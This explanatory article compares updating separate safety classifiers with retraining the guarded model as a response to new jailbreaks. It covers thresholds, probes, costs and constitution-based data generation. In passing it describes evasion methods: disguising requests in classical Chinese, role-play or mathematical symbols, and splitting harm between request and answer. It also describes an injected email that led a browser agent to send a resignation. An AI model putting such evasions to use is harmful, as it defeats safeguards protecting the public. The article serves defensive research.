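# Updating safety classifiers as a faster response to new attacks than retraining the model

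## What is a classifier safeguard, and how does it differ from training the model?

A classifier safeguard is an AI system that checks whether requests to a general-purpose model, or the model's answers, are harmful, and blocks those that are. Developers train it separately from the general-purpose model, called the guarded model, and run the two together. The best-documented classifiers cover a few severe kinds of misuse, mainly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and with cyberattacks. They supplement the older protection of training the guarded model itself to decline harmful requests.

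Determined users get around both with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a system to give help its safeguards should have blocked. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states that no defence is perfectly robust and that attackers typically find new ways past defences that used to work. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic judged it "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

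No safeguard has stayed unbroken, so the speed of repair matters as well as the strength of the defence on release day. The argument for updating a separate classifier is that it is easier to repair than the model it guards. Anthropic made a version of this claim in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), writing that it could rapidly adapt the constitution, the written rules from which it generates a classifier's training data, as people discovered new attacks. The relevant measure is response time, from the first use of a new attack until an effective fix is running.

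### The path of a request

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that guards a chatbot with two classifiers. When someone types a prompt, such as a chemistry question, an input classifier scores it, and the system blocks the exchange if the score is above a set threshold. Otherwise the guarded model starts to answer, and an output classifier scores the growing answer at every token (a word or a piece of one). If a score crosses the threshold partway through, the system stops the answer there. If none does, the user gets an ordinary answer and has no particular reason to know that a classifier was involved.

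Developers score answers as they stream because users expect words to appear at once. This is awkward because the classifier has to estimate from the opening of an answer whether the complete answer will be harmful. For an answer of T tokens, it estimates p(y = 1 | t₁ … tₖ) for each k up to T, where y = 1 means that the complete answer is harmful. A late flag is less useful than an early one because it can't take back text the user has already read. Protection also depends on the surrounding software. During one round of testing, Sharma and colleagues found that an implementation error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

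When a classifier flags a request, the system can send it to a less capable model instead of refusing it. This is called fallback, and the reasoning is that a weaker model is less able to give dangerous help. Anthropic's guide for software developers, *Refusals and fallback*, describes how this works on its current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The decline can come before any output or partway through an answer. If the developer has switched fallback on, another model then answers, and the response is labeled with that model's name. On a streamed request, the substitute continues from the partial text. For about an hour afterwards, the service tries to send later turns of that conversation straight to the substitute, which avoids paying for a decline at every turn. The routing depends on the policy area, and in some areas there is no recommended substitute, so the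 refusal stands. OpenAI's arrangement is more manual. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex can choose to retry a prompt on a lower-capability model.

### What the classifier scores

Attackers learned to get past separate checks on the request and the answer by dividing the harm between them, so that the answer looked innocent on its own. An exchange classifier closes much of this gap by judging the answer together with the request that produced it. Cunningham and colleagues built one that scores the request first, then keeps scoring the request and answer together as the answer arrives. They used their existing input classifier for this, without special training. Per attempt, hired testers found serious holes in it less than half as often as in the older pair of classifiers, though the ratio is rough because it rests on counts of 2 and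 13. The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

Most of these classifiers are smaller language models that a developer has fine-tuned (trained further on examples of one narrow task). Anthropic has used versions of Claude Haiku, its small model. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier used at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company, that has 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

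A probe is far smaller still. As the guarded model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, at each of its layers. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of those numbers and squeezes the result into a probability:

score = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are the only values learned in training, and σ is the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The guarded model already computes the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier the size of the 4-billion-parameter version.

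A probe also depends on the activations of one particular model, so it is only partly separate from that model. A developer who retrains or replaces the model will presumably have to fit the probe again, or at least check that it still works.

Developers combine these parts. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues recommend, a probe scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a fine-tuned Haiku classifier. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to flag the exchange. When they ran it on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%. OpenAI also screens in two steps, but says its first step for biology only checks whether the content is about biology.

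### What a threshold does

A classifier gives each exchange a score, and developers choose the threshold above which an exchange is blocked. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless exchanges. Developers often start by deciding what share of ordinary conversations they are willing to refuse. Cunningham and colleagues set their threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how well it stopped attacks. In a two-step system, the first step can use a much lower threshold, because an exchange that crosses it is checked more closely before any refusal.

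Anthropic sometimes sets the threshold low on purpose, as it did for Claude Fable 5, so that the classifier also blocks requests that are probably benign. It calls these requests a safety margin. An attacker whose jailbreak only gets answers to requests within the margin gains little of value. Moving the threshold requires no training, which makes it the crudest repair and probably the fastest.

### Training the model to decline

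Safety training changes the guarded model's own weights, the parameters that hold what it has learned. The developer trains the model on harmful requests and reinforces answers that decline them, until it declines such requests without an outside system. Software can distinguish the model's own refusals from a classifier's. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, another developer guide, lists a classifier's refusal as a response with a special stop code, while a refusal that the model writes arrives as standard text, like any other answer.

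This division affects what "jailbreak" means in a report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the flagship model the company released that September, describes jailbreaks as prompts "designed to circumvent model refusal training". OpenAI tested these prompts without its production classifiers, so one that succeeds there may still fail against the full product. A prompt can also get past a classifier and still be refused by the model. Sharma and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but together let less through than any single slice.

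Ming and colleagues see two weaknesses in relying only on safety trained into the model's weights. It is expensive to update, and an attacker who gets around it faces no other safeguard.

### What "retraining the model" can mean

Here, retraining means any change to the guarded model's weights made to improve its safety. Retraining jobs vary widely in size, so people who disagree about how long retraining takes are sometimes talking about different jobs.

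A small safety fine-tune briefly trains the finished model on additional examples, such as correct refusals of a new attack. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* shows what a small change can involve, although that change was a general improvement rather than a response to an attack. OpenAI made "small incremental post training improvements" to a near-final version of the model before launch, then had to decide which earlier test results still applied. It carried over the risk recommendations from red teaming (deliberate attempts to break the system) and two results on persuasion, and ran all the other tests on the final version.

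Repeating post-training is a larger undertaking. In post-training, which follows a model's initial training on an enormous body of text, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, reason and decline requests. Repeating this stage lets a developer build in safety alongside the model's other behaviors, as OpenAI did with Astra's protections for users under 18, but it can also change any of those other behaviors.

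A developer can also train a new model and change even the initial training text. This sometimes makes the model much more resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI notes in the system card that it built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, which puts those models at a disadvantage in such comparisons.

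Updating a classifier is almost certainly faster than training a new model. Whether it is faster than a small fine-tune of the existing model is less clear, because updating a classifier is usually a small fine-tune too, though of a smaller network with one task. Developers can also edit the standing instructions that accompany each request, which requires no training. OpenAI keeps GPT-5.6's rules on when to ask a user for confirmation in these instructions, partly so that it can change them quickly.

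### Counting successes and mistakes

Some jailbreaks unlock a single answer, while a universal jailbreak works for most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues worry most about universal jailbreaks because a novice trying to carry out a long technical process needs detailed help at many steps and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. A jailbreak that works only now and then is of limited use to such a person, whereas a universal one in effect removes the safeguards. In practice, researchers test for universal jailbreaks with a short list of questions. Cunningham and colleagues used eight, and counted an answer as harmful if it earned at least half the marks that an unguarded model's answer earned on a checklist of details.

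Two rates recur in this field. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the classifier flags. With invented counts:

| | Total | Flagged | Not flagged | Harmful answer obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack attempts | 1,000 | 940 | 60 | 50 |
| Harmless exchanges | 100,000 | 100 | 99,900 | 0 |

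The attack success rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. The classifier missed 60 attacks, or 6%, but ten of those failed because the guarded model declined or wrote something useless. The false-positive rate is 100 out of 100,000, or 0.1%.

Both figures can be misleading. Real traffic contains far fewer attacks than the table. If there were only 20 attacks among the 100,000 harmless exchanges, the same classifier would catch about 19 of them and still flag 100 harmless exchanges, so more than four in five of its flags would be mistakes. The attack success rate usually describes one attempt, but attackers can try again. At 5% per attempt, 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 64% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. To account for repeated attempts, OpenAI scores Astra in some tests on whether it withstands every one of *n* attempts.

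### Two kinds of novelty

Ming and colleagues distinguish two kinds of new attack. Sometimes the harm is familiar and only the form is new. For example, users took the kinds of requests that Sangfor's guardrail could already block and rewrote them in classical Chinese, wrapped them in role-play or disguised them in mathematical symbols. The underlying requests were the same, but the text no longer resembled anything in the training data.

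In other cases, the request is ordinary in form but its subject is new. In one of Sangfor's examples, a bank's traffic contained requests for help with gambling, a category that nobody had trained the guardrail to block. A filter that looks for strange-looking text would not have caught them, because they involved no trickery.

When an attack uses a new disguise, the existing rules about what is harmful still hold, but the classifier needs examples of the disguise. Some of these must be harmless, or it may learn to block everything written in classical Chinese, for instance. When the subject is new, someone has to decide what counts as harmful before training can start. For gambling, Sangfor had to separate instructions on how to gamble from academic discussion of gambling and warnings against it.

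## Why would a classifier be cheaper and quicker to update than the model?

The case for updating the classifier rests on four premises:

1. A classifier has fewer parameters than the model it guards, so training it takes less computation.
2. It has one narrow task with clear labels, so developers can make training data for it quickly.
3. It has no general abilities for a bad update to damage, so it needs less testing.
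4. If an update goes wrong, developers can easily return to the previous version.

A cheaper update isn't necessarily quicker, because it can still wait days for review, and a developer with enough chips can finish even an expensive training job quickly.

### Fewer parameters

A common rule of thumb for the cost of fine-tuning is

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counting repeats. Running a network forward takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many large models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and for those N is the number of active parameters.

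Suppose a developer could train either a classifier with 1.7 billion parameters, the size of Sangfor's, or the model it guards, with 49 billion active parameters, on the same examples of a new attack. The amount of training data is the same, so training the model takes 49 ÷ 1.7, or about 29 times, as much compute. The difference in hardware is probably larger, because the chips that train the model must also hold its inactive parameters in memory.

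Still, updating the larger model can be inexpensive even if it takes 29 times as much compute. Ming and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier on eight Nvidia H100 chips in about six hours, or 48 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that comes to $144. Two of their six updates needed a second stage of training that took about eight more hours, for a total of 112 GPU-hours and $336 each. Scaling the basic run up by 29 gives about 1,400 GPU-hours and $4,200 for the larger model, if it uses the chips as efficiently. That is very little for a company that trains frontier models, given that Sharma and colleagues paid $95,000 in bounties in a single program of human testing.

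The gap is far larger when compared with training the guarded model from scratch. The table uses assumed totals of 300 million tokens for each fine-tune and 15 trillion for the full run.

| Job | Parameters in use | Training tokens | Operations | Cost relative to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the classifier | 1.7 billion | 300 million | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| Fine-tune the guarded model | 49 billion | 300 million | 8.8 × 10¹⁹ | 29 |
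| Train the guarded model from scratch | 49 billion | 15 trillion | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 million |

In the last row, the difference in network size accounts for a factor of 29 and the extra text for the remaining factor of 50,000. A small safety fine-tune needs almost none of that extra text. Comparing a classifier update with a full training run therefore exaggerates the classifier's advantage, since no sensible developer would train a new model from scratch to stop one jailbreak.

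Not every classifier is small. In their first prototype, Sharma and colleagues guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers fine-tuned from the same model, so there was no saving from size. They later switched to the smaller Haiku. But when they trained classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data, the larger ones consistently caught more attacks at a fixed false-positive rate. A developer who shrinks a classifier to make updates cheaper probably gives up some protection.

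Probes may avoid part of this tradeoff. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe nearly matched a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 on about 7,000 recorded attack attempts. They estimate that running a probe takes about 21,000 times less computation than running a classifier with 4 billion parameters. For a guarded model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe has 46 × 4,096 = 188,416 weights. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, for a total of about 377,000 operations per token.

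Training a probe saves much less computation, because the developer has to run the guarded model to obtain the activations. For a model with 27 billion parameters, that takes about 54 billion operations per training token, while fine-tuning a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 24 billion. The probe may still take less computation to train overall, because Cunningham and colleagues needed only about a quarter of their dataset to train one, and more examples didn't help. They could also train several versions of the probe on the same activations.

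An update can skip training altogether. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) describes guardrails that search for stored examples whose activations resemble those of the new request. Updating such a guardrail could be as simple as adding examples to the store. Ming and colleagues are skeptical of methods that rely on a memory of past attacks, because someone has to encounter an attack before the system can store it and because the methods generalize weakly to variants.

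### A narrow task with clear labels

Each training example for a classifier needs little more than a label of harmful or harmless, while fine-tuning the model it protects usually also requires examples of good answers.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows how much extra effort this can take. It describes how Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads for a user, such as an email. The researchers generated varied conversations and then thousands of attacks that worked on them. For each attack, they also needed a response that ignored the hidden instructions and still did what the user had asked. They produced these responses by adding a warning to the prompt, then used another model to filter out any that had obeyed the attacker. They kept the responses close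 to the model's usual output to limit any loss of quality. They also used reinforcement learning, which did not require these responses.

Sharma and colleagues say that they could adapt their classifiers quickly during development, without collecting data by hand. In contrast, fine-tuning the guarded model on successful attacks did not reliably generalize in preliminary experiments, for example from text to code. This evidence is relevant but limited, because they give no timings for either approach and no figures for the fine-tuning results, and the models are now old.

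The labels are also less clear than the premise suggests. Take two conversations that open with the same harmless sentences, after which only one turns harmful. Each has a single label for the whole exchange, so ordinary training pushes a streaming classifier to score the shared opening at 0.5, even though there is nothing wrong with it. Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by giving each position *t* in the text a different weight in training:

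wₜ = exp(zₜ / τ) ÷ Σ exp(zₛ / τ)

Here zₜ is the probe's raw score averaged over 16 tokens, the sum runs over all positions *s*, and τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. An opening that scores low gets almost no weight, so the probe incurs little penalty for continuing to score it as harmless. A confident false alarm gets a large penalty because its weight is high. Developing this method took some research, but developers can reuse it in later updates.

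A classifier with a narrow task can also need more updates. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* points out that fine-tuned classifiers need new data and retraining whenever the policy or domain changes.

### No general abilities to damage

A bad update to the guarded model might make it worse at programming or too cautious about medical questions. A classifier doesn't write code or answer questions, so a bad update would make it miss attacks or flag harmless exchanges, and developers can test for both directly.

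However, updating a classifier can also make it lose abilities. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) warns of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new threat makes a classifier worse at detecting old ones. The paper also calls the cost of full retraining prohibitive. It proposes adding a separate expert classifier for each new threat and using a router to send it the relevant inputs, so the developer trains only the new expert and the router.

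*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that learned some attacks built from fixed templates in two update steps, while the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, took four to six. The new classifier kept its accuracy on familiar prompts, but more complex attacks took more adaptation.

Ming and colleagues handle forgetting by starting again from the base model at each update and training on all the data they have kept so far. This weakens the 29-fold saving, which assumed equal data. Their first version had a training set of about 200,000 records, while each update generated about 4,000 new examples. If the classifier had to relearn all 200,000 records but the developer could fine-tune the guarded model on the 4,000 new ones alone, the classifier update would take more compute. Multiplying parameters by records, and assuming records of equal length, gives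 1.7 × 200,000 = 340,000 for the classifier and 49 × 4,000 = 196,000 for the model. This is an extreme case, because a developer would probably mix ordinary data into the model's fine-tune to protect its other abilities, but it shows that the saving depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters.

Retraining can damage the guarded model, but doesn't always. Google's researchers reported no unacceptable loss of general ability after training Gemini 2.5 against prompt injection, and the model scored about as well as other leading models on a public leaderboard. The researchers still had to check for damage, as OpenAI did when it reran most of its tests after a small change to o3-mini.

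### Easy rollback

Ming and colleagues say that starting each update from the base model also lets a developer discard a bad version without leaving any trace of it in the next one. But a developer who keeps the old weights can restore a guarded model too, so I don't consider rollback alone a strong argument.

Developers can roll back a separate classifier without changing the answers users get when their exchanges aren't blocked. Restoring an older version of the model it guards changes the answers for everyone and also removes any unrelated improvements that came with the update.

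A separate classifier is also easier to test before release. Cunningham and colleagues first ran their final system as a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores live traffic without blocking anything. The developer can then count how often it would have refused. Testing a retrained model this way would require generating a second answer to every request and judging which was better.

### Testing and release

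On these figures, a classifier saves a few thousand dollars of computing compared with a small safety fine-tune. Much of any practical advantage must therefore come from testing and releasing a narrow component instead of a general-purpose model.

In Ming and colleagues' test, a new version of the classifier passes if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The score is F1, which falls when a classifier misses attacks or flags harmless exchanges. A rule this short would probably not be enough to test a model that people use for everything from tax questions to programming.

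Faster training would shorten only part of the process. In a typical Sangfor update, training took about six of the roughly 16 hours, and writing and checking examples took most of the rest. A developer who retrained the guarded model would also have to do much of that work. Ming and colleagues say their pace now depends on how quickly new threats appear and how long release review takes, not on engineering effort.

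However, a single score is not enough to test a classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs can act as jailbreaks, so they consider testing the whole system essential. They also warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can overfit to a limited set of cases, and they recommend regular human red teaming. Sharma and colleagues suggest testing each kind of jailbreak separately, because a new version of a classifier can score better overall but be much weaker against one kind.

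A classifier update is plausibly faster than a small fine-tune of the model, but no published study appears to have timed both against the same attack. Ming and colleagues compare their system with manual updates and with AdaptiveGuard, but all three change only the classifier, not the model it guards. A fair comparison would give two teams the same examples and release standard, then measure how long each took to get a working fix to users.

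### Models that developers retrained against new attacks

In at least one case, retraining a model was fast enough to serve as a response to new attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an update to the agent in its Atlas browser, which reads web pages and clicks and types for the user. OpenAI had trained a language model to find prompt injections that worked on the agent. This attacker could test a draft attack in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and revise the attack before finalizing it. In one demonstration, it planted an email that led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply.

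After the automated attacker found a new class of attacks, OpenAI trained the agent's model against them and released the new version to all Atlas users. OpenAI calls this process a "rapid response loop" and says it could also use it against attacks it observes in the wild.

OpenAI doesn't say how long it took to go from discovery to release, or how much it cost. It also strengthened other safeguards in the same update and didn't publish success rates from before and after, so we can't tell how much the new model contributed. Still, the case shows that a developer can treat model retraining as a regular security update.

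Gemini is a weaker counterexample. Google's researchers added their attack data to the normal development of Gemini 2.5 and left the rest of the training process unchanged. This is presumably a cheap way to retrain, since the company was going to train the model anyway. But users have to wait for the next model to get the protection.

The results also show that a developer can easily overestimate a fix by testing it only on old attacks. On 1,799 prompts containing attacks the researchers had optimized against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. When they optimized new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, the average success rate across three attack methods and two scenarios was 42%, down from 89% for the older model. The strongest method still succeeded 94.6% of the time in a calendar scenario whose tools the researchers had left out of the training data. A developer who tests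 an updated classifier only on old attacks could overestimate it in the same way.

In that calendar scenario, adding a warning to the prompt worked much better and required no training. The warning told the model not to reveal private information after reading untrusted material. The strongest attack method then succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against the fine-tuned Gemini 2.5. The drawback is that users sometimes want the model to share private information with someone they trust.

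Google's researchers argue for retraining partly because they consider external filters brittle, and because filters don't stop the model from confusing trusted instructions with untrusted data. This is a reasonable argument about prompt injection, but the only filters they tested were a statistical check for odd text and general-purpose models prompted to act as judges. They did not fine-tune a classifier on the attacks, so their results are weak evidence against doing that.

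### The cost of running a classifier

A classifier adds to the cost of every request, even when nobody has found a new attack, whereas fine-tuning the guarded model leaves its running cost about the same.

Running the classifier can soon take more compute than updating it. Training takes about 6N operations per token and processing traffic takes about 2N, so the totals are equal once the classifier has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. After an update on 300 million tokens, that means 900 million tokens of traffic. The exchanges that Sharma and colleagues sampled averaged about 19,900 tokens, most of them in the input, so about 45,000 such exchanges would reach that total.

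The 29-fold saving on training lasts longer, but running the classifier eventually uses it up. In the example above, fine-tuning the classifier instead of the guarded model saves about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. A 1.7-billion-parameter classifier uses that many to read 25 billion tokens, or about 1.3 million exchanges. A busy service that installed a classifier only to save computation on updates could easily use more computation overall. If the classifier is already running for protection, though, replacing it with a new version of the same size doesn't increase the computation needed to run it.

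Developers have reduced this cost. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic estimated that the classifiers in their 2025 system added 23.7% to the cost of running the guarded model. They based the estimate on Anthropic's prices and 1,000 sampled exchanges, and assumed that the classifiers read each complete answer once instead of scoring it as it streamed. About 97% of the tokens the classifiers had to read were in the inputs.

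In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They reported overhead relative to their version of the older design, which they set at 100, rather than as a percentage of the cost of running the guarded model.

| System | Relative overhead | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | Starting point |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | A larger classifier reads the answers |
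| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | A smaller classifier screens everything and passes on about 10% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | A probe screens everything and passes on about 5.5% |

In the two-classifier system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second. But it read every exchange, while the second read only about a tenth of them, so the first accounted for about 77% of the total compute (0.33 ÷ (0.33 + 0.10)). Replacing it with a probe removed almost all of that share. Better software and newer classifiers also reduced the total.

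Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% overhead if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, so running cost is a minor objection to using a classifier.

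## How are a few examples of an attack turned into an updated classifier?

When a new attack gets past a classifier, the developer may have only a handful of examples to work from, and sometimes just one. These are the main ways to turn them into a fix, from roughly the quickest to the slowest:

1. Move the threshold.
2. Add a filter that blocks text matching a pattern.
3. Put examples of the attack in the classifier's prompt.
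4. Rewrite the policy that the classifier reads.
5. Refit a small classifier on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
6. Fine-tune the classifier.
7. Revise the constitution and generate new training data from it.

The order is approximate, because a policy change that takes a minute to type can take a month to agree on. Adding examples or rewriting a policy works only if the classifier is a language model that follows written instructions, so neither method works for probes.

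*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the first systematic test of quick fixes like these. It compares four of them (text patterns, examples in the prompt, a classifier on embeddings and fine-tuning), plus one that works on the guarded model's prompt. The comparison measures how well each method stops kinds of attack that it has seen only a few times.

### Fixes that need no training

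A developer can adjust the threshold knowing only how the classifier scored the attack and how it scores ordinary traffic. Suppose the classifier blocks anything above 0.5 and gave the attack 0.45. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would block the attack, but also every harmless exchange that scores between 0.4 and 0.5. Well-disguised attacks tend to score much lower, and no usable threshold would catch one that scored 0.02, about the same as a question about gardening.

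Developers may also have little room to lower a classifier's threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their input and output classifiers, then kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives. One limit allowed an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on longer WildChat conversations. A developer already at such a limit can't lower a threshold without exceeding it. Anthropic initially set a larger safety margin for Claude Fable 5 than for its other models, and says the classifiers might change as it learns from real use.

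A text pattern, or regular expression, is a formula for matching strings of characters, such as any run of ten digits. Peng and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write one for each attack they had observed or generated. The model got up to five tries, with feedback if the pattern failed to match the attack or matched a harmless prompt. The filter blocked a request if any pattern matched. These filters take little compute to run and are easy to inspect, but an attacker can evade them by rewording the attack. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers the stricter protections the company introduced with Claude Opus 4, lists pattern filters among the layers it might add if jailbreaks became too common or too hard to patch.

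A developer can also put examples of the attack in the classifier's prompt. Peng and colleagues stored known attacks and added the five most similar to each new request. This needs no training, but it makes every check longer. Sharma and colleagues found that a general-purpose model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, usually became a better classifier as they added examples to its prompt. It still didn't match a trained classifier built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the method doesn't easily work on answers as they stream.

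### Rewriting the policy

Some classifiers read a written policy each time they judge a text, so a developer can change what they block by editing the policy. OpenAI released two of them in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The developer supplies a policy and a piece of content, and the model reasons about whether the content violates the policy before giving a verdict. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), an internal version called Safety Reasoner lets the company update its policies faster than it could retrain a classifier, though OpenAI doesn't say how much faster.

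OpenAI recommends this approach when a harm is new or changing, the subject is too nuanced for small classifiers, there are too few examples to train on, or good explanations matter more than speed. A developer facing a new attack may well have too few examples, but speed also matters if the classifier has to check a live conversation.

The accuracy figures come from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In the first test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right. The other two tests used public datasets and F1 scores.

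| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores in the first column are lower than the models' accuracy on each policy. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, but if there were five and errors on them were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each. The gap between gpt-oss-120b and its safeguard version is more informative, because it suggests that training for the task helps a lot when a model has to apply several policies.

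Every model in the table reads a policy, so the table doesn't compare this approach with ordinary trained classifiers. On that question, OpenAI says only that a dedicated classifier can still be more accurate if trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples, and that training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. A policy-reading classifier may therefore be most useful as a stopgap while the developer collects enough examples to train an ordinary one.

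Policy-reading classifiers also take a lot of compute to run. In some launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of its total compute on safety reasoning, which adds about 19% to the compute used for everything else (0.16 ÷ 0.84). It reduces this by screening in two steps. Sometimes it also runs the larger classifier in the background, so that users don't have to wait and OpenAI can still step in if the classifier finds something unsafe.

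Editing the policy helps most when the subject of the attack is new, as gambling was for Sangfor's classifier. A new disguise is harder to address this way, because the policy already forbids the underlying request. The developer can try adding a description of the disguise. For example, Sharma and colleagues told one of their prompted classifiers to flag any attempt to teach the model a code, whatever the code concealed. This instruction covers a whole class of attacks, but it would also block harmless word puzzles.

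When an edit doesn't work, the developer can read the model's reasoning to find out why, but OpenAI warns that this reasoning can contain invented content that doesn't reflect the policy.

### Refitting and fine-tuning

The smallest training job is fitting a classifier on embeddings. Peng and colleagues used logistic regression, which has the same form as a probe, but its inputs come from a small separate model that reads the user's prompt, so the guarded model doesn't have to run. They trained the classifier on 6,000 harmless prompts and about as many attacks, and gave each harmless prompt five times the weight of an attack.

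Updating the classifier takes very little computation because the embedding model stays fixed. Keeping the embedding model fixed also limits what the classifier can learn. If the embedding model gives an attack and a harmless prompt almost the same numbers, no choice of classifier weights will separate them.

A few examples can greatly improve a small detector. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) describes detectors that identify jailbreaks from the internal representations of models that process both images and text. The researchers tested them on conversations that seem harmless at first and become more malicious over several turns. The detectors failed when their training data contained no such conversations. Adding only five to ten examples improved them dramatically, and they stayed precise on the original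 data. However, the test set had only 100 samples, and the paper describes the new attack as fairly close to the detectors' existing training data.

Fine-tuning changes the weights of the classifier itself, so the classifier can learn distinctions it couldn't make before. Peng and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original matrix of weights W alone and trains a small correction to it:

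W′ = W + (α / r) · B · A

B and A are long, thin matrices, and r is the length of their short side. The researchers set r to 8 and α, which controls the strength of the correction, to 32. For a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million weights, B and A together have 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many. The training run was also short, with one pass through about 12,000 prompts, half of them harmless, in batches of 32, or about 375 steps. The researchers then reset the threshold so that the system refused the same share of requests as before.

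A fine-tune like this needs thousands of varied examples, and a developer who has just discovered an attack doesn't have them. With only a few, the classifier can learn to recognize only those prompts and miss other versions of the attack. The developer can generate more examples from written rules or from the attack itself.

### Generating examples from a constitution

Sharma and colleagues describe the constitution method in these steps:

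1. **Write the rules.** The developers list categories of harmful and harmless content. In a constitution for chemical weapons, acquiring restricted chemicals is harmful, and high-school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking are harmless. The harmless list also includes unrelated crimes such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier isn't supposed to judge them.
2. **Generate examples.** A model without safety training writes requests in each category, followed by harmful and harmless answers. Another model filters out any accidental refusals.
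3. **Augment them.** Software and language models rewrite the examples in other languages, in other words and in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes. The meaning stays the same, so the label does too.
4. **Add ordinary requests.** The developers mix in harmless requests collected from contractors, which helps to keep false positives down.
5. **Train the classifiers.** The input classifier learns to judge a whole request, and the output classifier learns to score an answer after every token.
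6. **Calibrate them.** The developers choose thresholds that catch as many attacks as possible within their limits on false positives.

Training an output classifier is awkward because the system can't reverse a decision to stop an answer. If the score crosses the threshold at one token and falls back at the next, the user has still lost the rest of the answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore gradually changed how they calculated the score during training:

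pₖ = (1 − ω) · σ(zₖ) + ω · max σ(zⱼ), for j ≤ k

Here zₖ is the classifier's raw score after k tokens. The value of ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. At first, training uses each position's own score, which keeps training stable. By the end, it uses only the highest score so far, as the classifier does when deployed.

Including examples generated from the harmless rules improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the training data already had a fixed pool of harmless text. The examples probably helped by improving the classifier's calibration. If a classifier can't tell school chemistry from weapons chemistry, the developer has to raise the threshold to avoid blocking students, and more attacks get through.

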